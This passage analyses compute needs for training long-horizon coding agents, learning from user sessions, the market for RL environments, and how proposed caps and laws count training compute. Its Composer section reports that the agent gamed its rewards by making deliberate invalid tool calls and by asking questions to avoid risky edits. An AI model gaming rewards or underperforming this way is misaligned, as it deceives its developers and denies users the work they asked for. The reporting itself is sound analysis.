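A is 1 if the grader accepts the reference solution and rejects an empty workspace, and 0 otherwise. C measures how much the parts of the program depend on each other, and S increases with the amount of code and the number of outside packages. An agent revises each task to raise Q, without anyone attempting the task. These revisions added 5.1 points to the final score on NL2Repo-Bench.

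### Short practice for long work

Training on short tasks would save the most compute, but the skill carried over little, if at all, to long tasks in RepoFactory's experiments. RepoFactory fine-tuned the same model on 11,000 trajectories from each of six existing collections of shorter software tasks, including OpenSWE and SWE-smith. Scores on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests long tasks, ranged from 22.6% to 25.2%, about the same as the model's 23.8% before fine-tuning. Training on long tasks did improve performance on shorter ones, raising the score on SWE-bench Verified from 65.8% to 72.2%.

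This is weaker evidence than it looks that developers must spend compute on long tasks, because five of the six short collections lowered the model's score even on the short tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The model had probably already learned most of what those collections could teach, so we can infer little from the experiment about what good short tasks would do. The growth from 50 turns to 130 in Qwen's training shows that an agent can learn to work for longer without a developer giving it longer and longer tasks. However, more turns do not necessarily mean more competence, and the tasks were still single software repairs and similar jobs.

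### How hard a cap bites on long tasks

Khatri and colleagues made about 768,000 attempts in a pass over their mathematics problems. With that many attempts, RL on a model with 32 billion active parameters would take 4 × 10^21 FLOP at 20,000 tokens per attempt, less than half the level at which the draft agreement requires approval. At 500,000 tokens per attempt, it would take almost all the compute allowed for post-training, and at 5 million, about ten times the allowed amount. A cap therefore restricts long-horizon agents more than models trained on shorter tasks when they learn through their own attempts, and the compute needed for attention makes the difference larger.

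A model with 3 billion active parameters could make the same 768,000 attempts at 500,000 tokens each without reaching the approval level, and at 5 million tokens each without breaking the limit, if its developer kept the compute used for attention low. Imitation would use even less compute. The cap most constrains a developer who wants a larger model to learn long tasks that no available teacher can do, or who can't get users to pay for the attempts as part of their ordinary work.

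Longer tasks certainly take more compute to train on, but nobody yet knows how many of them an agent needs. RepoFactory's results were still improving at 5,577 environments, the largest number tested. If agents need tens of thousands of tasks at millions of tokens each, the proposed limit would allow only the smallest models to learn them through RL. Even a model with 32 billion active parameters could train on them within the limit if a few hundred were enough.

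## Learning from the people who use the agent

A developer with a popular agent already has customers who pay for long attempts at real work. Each customer brings a task and reacts to the result, so the developer gets tasks to train on and a rough way to grade the agent's work without building or buying either.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test, and the agent edits three files. The programmer keeps two of the edits, undoes the third and writes, "You broke the login page." The editing software can record all of this. Keeping an edit suggests good work, while undoing one or sending an annoyed reply suggests poor work. An abandoned session is harder to interpret, because the programmer may have given up or just taken a break. The agent's developer converts these signals into rewards, trains the model on them and deploys the new version, whose users then produce more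 signals.

The loop from user sessions to an updated model can take months or minutes. Some developers store sessions and use them to train a later model. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used trillions of tokens of its users' work to train Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. A developer can also update the deployed model every few hours with a batch of recent sessions. In continuous online RL, training runs in the background and uses each user's reaction soon after it arrives.

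### Cursor's updates every few hours

The clearest published case is a model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Each prediction is a single step, so Tab is not an agent, but it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

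$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The calculation behind each update is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to deploy every new version before it can collect data for the next update. That takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which makes it less distracting but is not a new programming skill.

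*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's parameters. It then runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if nothing has become much worse. Despite the name "real-time RL", Cursor updates the model in batches, because each cycle takes about five hours.

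Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and measuring them takes many users. For example, if 10% of sessions drew a dissatisfied reply with the old version, about 9.7% would with the new one. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about 140,000 sessions with each version.

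Composer also learned to game its rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and rewrote the reward. Cursor wants Tab to do nothing when it is unsure, but an agent that avoids difficult work is not very useful.

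Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also easier to catch, because people who need the work done will notice when the agent doesn't do it. That is plausible when the agent skips an edit, but less convincing when it writes code that looks right and has a hidden fault, since the user may be satisfied for months.

### Learning continuously from replies

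*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open research system that trains continuously and connects to OpenClaw, a personal agent that works on a user's own devices. After each action, a separate model reads the user's reply or the tool's output and rates the action several times as good, bad or neither. The majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judging model also writes a short hint.

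The system then shows the agent's model the same situation with the hint included, and records which tokens become more or less probable. It trains the model to make similar predictions without the hint. The training objective combines both signals:

$$L=w_{\text{reward}}L_{\text{reward}}+w_{\text{hint}}L_{\text{hint}}$$

The first term makes well-rated actions more likely, the second measures how far the model's predictions are from the predictions it makes when given a hint, and the weights w set their relative importance. Every action the judge scores has a vote, but only some replies contain a useful correction.

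The hints address a weakness of RL on long tasks, where a single reward covers the whole rollout. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a similar technique that Cursor used to train a later version of its agent. One call to a nonexistent tool hardly affects the final reward of a rollout with hundreds of calls, so Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at the point of the mistake and trained the model towards the choice it made with the reminder.

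Wang and colleagues report that their system matched a user's preferences after about 10.3 sessions, faster than methods that store memories or written skills, but they used simulated users from several professions. Jackson and colleagues warn that simulating users always introduces some error, and a real user would be less consistent than a program and might not bother to explain what went wrong.

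### What the laboratories may train on

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow themselves to train on individual customers' sessions, but under different conditions. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' use of ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless they opt out. It doesn't train on data from business customers or API users unless they opt in. Anthropic trains on consumers' chats and coding sessions if they choose to allow it, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Its *Data policies* for the coding agent Claude Code say that it keeps consumers' data for five years if they allow training and 30 days if they don't.

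OpenAI and Anthropic have separate data rules for conversations that users rate. At OpenAI, a thumbs up or down can make the entire conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years and may also train on them.

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would train on prompts, code and outputs from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that, according to GitHub's chief product officer, training on data from employees of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had already raised acceptance rates in internal tests.

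These terms permit companies to train, but they don't show how much training the companies do. None of them commits a company to updating its models every few hours.

### Dwarkesh Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI labs waste most of what they could learn from deployment. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he describes their current strategy as a bet that millions of gradable tasks in thousands of environments will produce a general agent. He doubts this will be enough, because a developer needs more than a reliable grader.

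A domain also has to be "grindable", meaning that many agents can attempt the same task in parallel from the same starting point. Programming is grindable because a thousand agents can each have a copy of the same repository. Ordering something from Amazon is easy to check but not grindable, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots. Developers can build copies of shopping sites, but they can't copy a court case, an election or the launch of a company. These may take years to produce a result, and nobody can rerun them with one decision changed.

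Much of what an agent needs to know about such work therefore becomes clear only once it is doing the work. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to serving users, and he complains that this does almost nothing to improve the model. Users' sessions with the agent could show what mistakes it makes and how the organisations that use it work in practice.

He concedes that today's methods learn too slowly for this. Tab improves because it can learn the same thing from hundreds of millions of requests a day, whereas one company's sessions contain too little data to train a model on that company's habits. His main hope is on-policy self-distillation, which resembles the hint method. The teacher is the model with everything it has seen in a long session, and training moves the model without that context towards the teacher's predictions. This needs no external grader.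 He also speculates about "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of a user's work and practises in it. Dreaming would use a lot of training compute, so a cap could restrict it even though the original experience came from users.

His point about grindability is convincing and helps explain why agents improve fastest at software. His claim that laboratories throw the data away is too strong, since their terms let them keep and train on many consumers' sessions, and Cursor trained Grok 4.5 on a huge number of them. But knowledge of how organisations work comes largely from business customers, whose data OpenAI and GitHub exclude from training by default, so contracts may limit the use of that data as much as training methods do.

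### Why user data is hard to learn from

User reactions are a noisy training signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction of the Tab method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer has not accepted it within ten seconds. If a programmer spends 11 seconds reading a good suggestion, the model is trained to treat it as bad. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) notes that people without expertise find it hard to rate software. Jackson and colleagues also call their training signal noisy and say they need large batches to make progress.

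Users also see only one attempt at each task, so GRPO has no group average to compare it with. A developer can use results from other users' tasks instead, but differences in difficulty then add more noise. Trying unusual behaviour on customers is also risky. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) points out that people may stop using a system that serves them badly, for example by deleting an app.

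Stored sessions can avoid this problem in programming. If the developer has a copy of the repository as it was when the user made the request, a model can attempt the job 64 times in private. Codex has a separate setting that lets users allow training on their full environments, which could supply such copies. The developer still needs a grader, and no such copy exists for a negotiation with a customer.

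Privacy is harder to protect once a model has learned from someone. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) examines how to remove one person's corrections from a robot that learns from many people. If a user only nudges the robot, 30% of the recorded action might come from that user and 70% from the robot's own choice, which already reflects what earlier users taught it. The proposed system logs every correction and saves a copy of the model before every update, so it can repeat the updates in order. A coding agent has a similar problem when a user changes two lines of its work and keeps the rest. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) outlines a system that trains on each recorded action once and then discards the data. This limits how much sensitive material a company holds, but it also removes the records needed to undo one person's influence.

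Frequent updates can damage skills the model already has. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose self-distillation partly because RL needs explicit rewards, which are often unavailable. *Denser neq Better* tested a version of the method and found that it helped models specialise faster but did not prevent forgetting, and that training could collapse on unfamiliar material. Cursor's tests before each deployment can catch such damage only in the skills they cover.

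An agent may be able to learn on the job without changing its parameters. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that models are getting better at using written notes and long contexts, and expects this to become quite useful. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that notes can teach new skills. If they can, a deployed agent could keep improving at a particular job without any training compute, so a cap on training would not limit that improvement.

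### Service compute and update compute

In ordinary RL, the developer runs every rollout to train the model. When the rollouts come from customers using the agent, generating them is inference that customers have paid for, and only the update that follows is clearly training. A rule that counts only the update would therefore leave out part of the compute that produced the improvement.

Suppose an agent with 32 billion active parameters processes 100 billion tokens for its users in five hours. The developer picks sessions containing 5 billion of those tokens and trains on them once. At the usual counts of 2 operations per parameter per token for inference and 6 for training, inference takes 6.4 × 10^21 operations and training takes 9.6 × 10^20.

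| Work in five hours | Tokens | FLOP | Kind of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving all users | 100 billion | 6.4 × 10^21 | Inference |
| Updating the model | 5 billion | 9.6 × 10^20 | Training |

Inference makes up 87% of the total, but only because the developer trains on one token in twenty. If it trained on every session, training would take three times as much compute as inference. Relabelling the rollouts as service would then save little. Under a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the developer could train on about 16 million rollouts of 32,000 tokens instead of 12 million.

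Most of the advantage comes from being able to choose which sessions to train on. A developer who generated 100 billion tokens in private and kept the best 5 billion would use about 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly eight times the compute of the update alone. When customers use the agent, the developer can make the same selection without using training compute to generate the tokens. It has to choose carefully, though, since Composer benefited in training from making broken tool calls because Cursor was discarding those sessions.

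The saving in money can be larger than the saving in FLOP, because customers can pay for the chips that generate attempts. Those chips made up four-fifths of the hardware in Khatri and colleagues' setup.

At one update every five hours, the updates use 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP a day. No single update in the example reaches the draft agreement's approval level of 10^22 FLOP, but the running total would pass that level in just over two days and the 10^23 limit in about 22 days. How much the limit restricts this kind of learning therefore depends on whether it applies to each update or to the running total.

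### Users and chips

Companies with enough users to learn from in this way are seldom short of compute, because serving those users already takes many chips. Cursor was a partial exception, with an enormous supply of user data but too little compute. When it announced its partnership with SpaceX, it said it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and that each increase in compute had produced a meaningfully better model, including a more than 20-fold increase in RL for Composer 1.5. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) welcomed access to what it called the largest fleet of graphics chips in the world.

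Cursor has an incentive to praise its new owner, but its work before the purchase supports the same conclusion. Although it had the best-documented system for learning from users, it still relied on very large training runs. Composer 2 started from Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute in the finished model came from that base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Even if the base took only 10^24 FLOP, Cursor's own training would have taken about 3 × 10^24, thirty times the draft agreement's limit on post-training.

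A cap could make user data more valuable, because companies with few users could no longer compensate with larger training runs. This would mainly help companies that were already popular. A start-up with 1,000 users who each ran five sessions a day would need eight weeks to collect the 280,000 sessions for one comparison like Cursor's, while a service with a million such users would need less than two hours.

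## Who can obtain training environments

A start-up with few users can't collect many tasks from them, so it has to download practice tasks, buy them or build its own. This is easier than it looks from the prices that frontier laboratories pay, because researchers and companies publish many tasks for free, and firms that build environments often sell the same product to several customers.

### Free libraries and collections

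Prime Intellect, which sells computing power and training software, opened its Environments Hub in August 2025. Developers share environments there much as programmers share code on GitHub. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect explains that a developer can use the same environment to test a model, train it with RL, or collect a large model's best attempts for a small model to imitate.

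The hub's environments run on Prime Intellect's verifiers library. Barber and Denain note that the library doesn't need a container for every task. Prime Intellect also pays bounties for new environments. Some environments draw on textbook questions and others on well-known benchmarks.

Prime Intellect's hosted training service, Lab, lets customers train LoRA adapters without chips of their own. These adapters are small sets of extra parameters that change how an otherwise fixed model behaves. MPost's *Prime Intellect Lab Goes Live As General Availability Platform* reports that researchers, start-ups and large teams carried out more than 10,000 training runs during Lab's beta. This is the best evidence that people use these tools, but the count is the company's own and doesn't distinguish a brief trial from a run that produced a useful agent.

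NeMo Gym, from the chip company Nvidia, is mainly software for building and running environments. In a guide for developers, Nvidia reports that it trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with 21 NeMo Gym verifiers and 37 datasets, generating about 1.2 million rollouts. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, generating and training on that many rollouts of 32,000 tokens each would take about 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval. The tools therefore work at large scale, at least for a company with many chips.

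Two other free tools do similar work. OpenEnv, from Meta and Hugging Face, gives environments a common interface, and the software behind Terminal-Bench runs command-line tasks in containers and grades them. These tools save a developer a lot of programming, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and check the graders.

Research groups also give away finished tasks. Anyone can download OpenSWE's 45,320 tasks with their containers, graders and the software that built them, which saves the $891,000 that Fu and colleagues spent on construction. Developers still need hardware to run the tasks. Fu and colleagues gave each container four processor cores and up to 24 gigabytes of memory when they checked their tasks. At that allocation, running 64 rollouts at once would take 256 cores and up to 1.5 terabytes of memory, besides the chips that run the model.

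Collecting good trajectories costs money too. Fu and colleagues spent about $3.20 per attempt on sampling and selection. At that rate, a small developer would pay about $12,700 to have a teacher model attempt 1,000 of the tasks four times each, and would keep roughly 290 trajectories.

### What a small training run costs

NVIDIA advises developers to test the untrained model first, to make sure that it sometimes succeeds, and then to run the grader on 50 to 100 of the model's outputs and compare the scores with their own judgment. For tasks with a clear right answer, NVIDIA recommends starting with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

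More elaborate rewards can help, but they also give the model more to exploit. One of the guide's examples gives a coding agent 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing some of the tests and 1 for finishing. An agent that never finishes could still collect 0.6. The guide warns that a model trained on too many partial rewards may learn to earn those rewards instead of doing the task.

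A first experiment with an adapter on a model of 1 to 8 billion parameters can start on a single modern chip. Suppose a developer has an 8-billion-parameter model attempt 500 free tasks 64 times each, at 20,000 tokens per attempt:

8 × (8 × 10^9) × 20,000 × 64 × 500 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would finish in about 29 hours, which costs less than $60 at $2 an hour. Text generation rarely reaches 40%, but even at 4% the run would take about 12 days and cost less than $600.

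Published runs cost more but are still cheap. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained each of their small Kaggle agents on eight chips for one to three days, which would cost about $400 to $1,200 at the same hourly price. Shen and colleagues put the cost of matching an earlier coding agent at $2,000, including the data. These sums leave out salaries and failed experiments, which probably cost a small team more than the chips do.

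### Exclusive and shared environments

A developer can buy tasks for work that free collections cover badly. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics and code tasks are the most plentiful, and that demand is growing fast for office tasks such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each, 500 tasks would cost $100,000 to $1 million. Mechanize estimated that a frontier laboratory may spend more on compute for a task than on the task itself, but a small developer's tasks would cost at least 170 times as much as the compute in the example above.

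An exclusive deal for a training environment costs four or five times as much as a shared one. Because another copy costs the seller almost nothing, it earns more by sharing once it has more than five customers. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, sellers also have a reason to sell quickly, because tasks lose value as models improve. For example, once a general model can make good slides, a developer can use it to produce example slides, or even a slide-making environment, and no longer needs to buy one.

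Developers who are behind can benefit when tasks lose value, because a task that is too easy to improve a frontier model may still be hard enough to improve a small one. If sellers discount their older tasks, small developers can buy useful material after the leading laboratories have finished with it. However, this would only help them catch up with last year's agents.

Buying from an experienced seller can also save training compute. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese laboratories have bought the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. If half of all environments are useless, a developer who buys only proven ones needs half as many rollouts to get the same amount of useful practice. Even if an exclusive contract stops a seller from reselling an environment, a seller that has corrected a faulty grader for one customer can avoid the same fault when it builds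 a similar environment for another.

Mercor, one of the largest sellers, has published results from training a model on its tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a large Qwen model with 17 billion active parameters. The model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million. With 64 attempts of 100,000 tokens per task, one pass through them would take about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, a sixth of the draft agreement's approval level. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, likewise describes large gains on specialised work from modest compute. Foody has a commercial interest in that claim because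 his company sells such tasks, and the trained model still failed nearly three-quarters of the test tasks on its first attempt.

### Sales to Chinese laboratories

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but American companies openly sell training data there. In November 2026, ChinaTalk published an investigation that put these sales at roughly half a billion dollars and linked nine firms to Chinese laboratories: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes points out that the evidence varies by firm and doesn't establish that all nine sold RL environments.

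| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Six Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms | Two entrepreneurs told Forbes, citing estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance |
| Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba | Data that ChinaTalk obtained; Forbes had seen messages suggesting purchases, but not what Alibaba bought |
| Mercor sells to another Chinese laboratory | One unnamed source at that laboratory |
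| Surge AI sold environments to Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot AI | Reporting by SemiAnalysis and Forbes; ChinaTalk found possible evidence for Tencent |
| AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, about half its revenue | Forbes's investigation |

The $500 million is the weakest of these figures. Forbes got it second-hand from two people in the business, and it covers all data labelling, with no separate amount for environments. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) describes a report by the campaign group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy that repeats the number, but the group took it from Forbes, so its report adds no independent support.

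Known sales account for less than a fifth of the estimated $500 million. Townhall reports that about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue came from China, in a quarter when its annualized revenue reached $2 billion. That would be at most $40 million a year. With AfterQuery's $50 million, the total is at most $90 million. Surge AI and the other firms would have to account for the remaining $410 million or more, which is possible but unconfirmed.

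Even $500 million is modest by American standards. It comes to about $83 million for each of the six laboratories. Hovde (2025) estimated in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each leading AI laboratory spent roughly $1 billion a year on annotation.

The firms have said little. When Forbes asked about their customers, some declined to comment and others said they don't name clients, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing did not answer the New York Post, according to *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Mercor's chief executive responded in December, after the founders of Micro1 and Scale, which also sell training data, publicly criticised the company. He confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue, and he denied helping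 anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. His figure may be consistent with the earlier 2%, because Mercor was growing fast.

Sellers seem to expect the trade to grow. Mercor will open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers, said two people with knowledge of its plans, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI. That doesn't show that Tencent bought the data, and ChinaTalk did not establish that anyone had sold environments for cybersecurity or biology.

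Not everyone agrees that Chinese laboratories depend on these purchases. Nathan Lambert, a former researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, visited several of them, and bayesiansapien (2026) summarises his impression as "build-not-buy", with laboratories building their own because the data on offer was relatively poor. Both accounts could be true if laboratories build most of their environments and buy a few that they can't easily make.

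Environments can also spread without a sale. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that hackers broke into Mercor in 2026. A more ordinary way to benefit from environments without buying them is to use a published model that was trained on them. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI's environments contributed a great deal to Z.ai's GLM-4.6, and Shen and colleagues then used that model as the teacher for SERA. If SemiAnalysis is right, expensive private environments helped train a small public agent whose developers didn't have to buy them.

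### What good tasks don't supply

Finding tasks is much easier than finding good ones. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many bad environments exist because people commonly have a model write "a buggy website which isn't useful". A large laboratory has the resources to test a hundred environments and discard most of them, but a small one may notice a fault only after a failed training run. If the environment came from a free collection, there is no seller to fix it.

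Some training material is hard to get at any price. The companies that make business software know best how their products work, and an outsider can copy a product's look without knowing the unusual cases its users run into. These companies often form partnerships with the leading laboratories. For instance, Anthropic works with Benchling on biology workflows, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Laboratories are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

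RL takes engineering skill as well. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer SFT because large RL systems are hard to build. Hosted services such as Lab make this easier. Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect says some large companies have nobody who can repair a faulty cluster of chips, so his company runs the cluster for them.

Models trained on open tasks still score below leading models, which shows how much these barriers matter. On SWE-bench Verified, the better of the two OpenSWE models scores about 11 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025. Part of the OpenSWE model's score also comes from its teacher and from Alibaba's pre-training of its base model. The gap is wider on whole software projects, where the small model trained with RepoFactory scores about 29 points below Claude Opus 5.

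Chinese laboratories are the closest thing to a test of whether environments can make up for a shortage of compute, because they can buy many of the same environments as American laboratories but not the same chips. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy argues that buying these environments has helped them build competitive models, and cites Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. However, SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* judges that Chinese laboratories have too little compute to reach the frontier.

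The test is rough, since these laboratories can also learn from the outputs of American models, and ChinaTalk admits that recent releases give conflicting evidence on whether SFT or RL contributes more. Moonshot's behaviour is still informative. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Moonshot pieced together capacity from several cloud providers to develop Kimi K3, then sought more advanced Nvidia chips for its next model. If Moonshot did buy Surge AI's environments, it still needed more chips, as one would expect if good tasks make each chip more valuable.

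## Which computation the limits count

Laboratories that can buy good tasks still want more chips, so a limit on computation would restrict them. How much it restricted them would depend on which operations they had to count. Shen and colleagues used about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to build SERA, a bug-fixing agent, from Qwen3-32B. That is roughly a seven-hundredth of the 10^24 FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose. If the training of the base model counts too, the total is about 7 × 10^24, seven times the cap. Counting the training of the teacher model, GLM-4.6, would add about 3.8 × 10^24 if its developer trained 32 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, bringing the total to nearly eleven times the cap.

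### The laws in force

No government has adopted a cap on training compute. The existing laws only set thresholds.

The European Union has the lowest threshold for the most capable models. The EU AI Act imposes requirements on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). According to the Act's preamble, developers should count pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data in the total.

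The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Cursor's Composer 2 would exceed that threshold, because Cursor put about three times as much compute into it as Moonshot AI had put into the base model. SERA would fall far below the threshold, as would a company that gave another developer's model the kind of reasoning training behind o1, which probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for o1's base model. A company could therefore make a model far more capable without becoming its provider under this rule.

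California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 used the same threshold and also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation took more than $5 million of compute, far more than the roughly $2,000 that SERA's data and training cost. Legislators later amended the act to bring it closer to California's.

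President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari lists the EU threshold as in force and finds that neither it nor the American order imposes any duty on inference.

### Four proposals for a cap

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the numbers in four proposals for international limits. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. Another, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes a "pause button" for large training runs. The other two are *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

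| Proposal | Ban on training above | Rule for post-training | Ban on speeds above | Licensing, monitoring or reporting from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | None | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and others | 10^27 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 per second |
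| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | None | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 per second |

It is unclear whether Al Ramiah and colleagues want a ban at 10^25. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists 10^25 as a ban in the later one, but the earlier one gives it as an example of an "initial ceiling" that triggers closer scrutiny. Miotti's 2023 treaty proposed a ban above 10^24, a thousandth of his newer figure.

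A cap of 10^27 would not stop a small agent like SERA, which used only about a hundredth of that amount even with its base model and teacher included. Aguirre chose a number above any training run at the time because he mainly wants the cap to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool and, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent dangerous systems short of superintelligence.

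The limits on speed wouldn't affect small agents either. An agent with 32 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second uses about 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so a system could run three million of them at once before reaching the lower limit. If a speed limit applied to training, it could matter more, because a run at 10^19 FLOP per second would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

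To keep AI tool-like, Aguirre relies instead on liability and safety rules for systems that are simultaneously autonomous, general and highly capable. Developers could escape the strictest liability by showing that a system is "passive", meaning that it can do little multistep work without a person "even under modest modification". That condition directly addresses cheap post-training. Training Qwen3-32B on SERA's trajectories doubled its score on SWE-bench Verified for a few thousand dollars, so Qwen3-32B's developer would struggle to show that the base model was passive.

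### Why one draft limits post-training separately

Scher and colleagues set the cap at 10^24 because they think models trained below it are safe with current methods, and because it leaves some margin for better methods. This reasoning works for new models, but not for those that were already trained above the cap, many of which anyone can download.

The drafters think governments can't feasibly stop people from using the published models but can prevent large modifications, since those take a lot of computation. The limit of 10^23 therefore applies only to the new training, not to the compute the developer used before. If the earlier compute counted too, any further training of these models would be illegal, even a half-hour run on 16 chips, which inspectors would have little chance of detecting.

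The draft counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, including more pre-training on ordinary text. Developers can't lower the count by switching to less precise arithmetic, because they must report the total number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

The definitions are less clear about repeated training. The draft bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, but its definition of a run leaves unclear whether successive runs on one model are counted together. If they aren't, ten runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each would total nearly 10^23 FLOP, yet none would need approval. Small, frequent updates from user sessions would avoid the limits in the same way. A rule that added up all training since the agreement began would prevent this.

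### What each rule counts

Aguirre has the most complete counting rule. It counts every computation in a model's training and data preparation that could have changed the model's output. If another model produced some of the data, the developer also counts that model's training, and so on back through earlier models. The total for a fine-tuned model therefore includes its base model's compute, and the total for a distilled model includes its teacher's. The rule excludes trial models that people examined and discarded.

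The table compares this with the laws and with the draft by Scher and colleagues. "Not named" means the rule doesn't mention the activity, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether it counts.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California | US order of 2023 (revoked) | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
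| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grader models | Not named | Not named | No | Not named | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes | Not named | No | Not named | Yes |
| Training the teacher | Not named | Not named | No | Only as a run of its own | Yes |
| Serving users | No | No | No | No | Only what leads to a given output |

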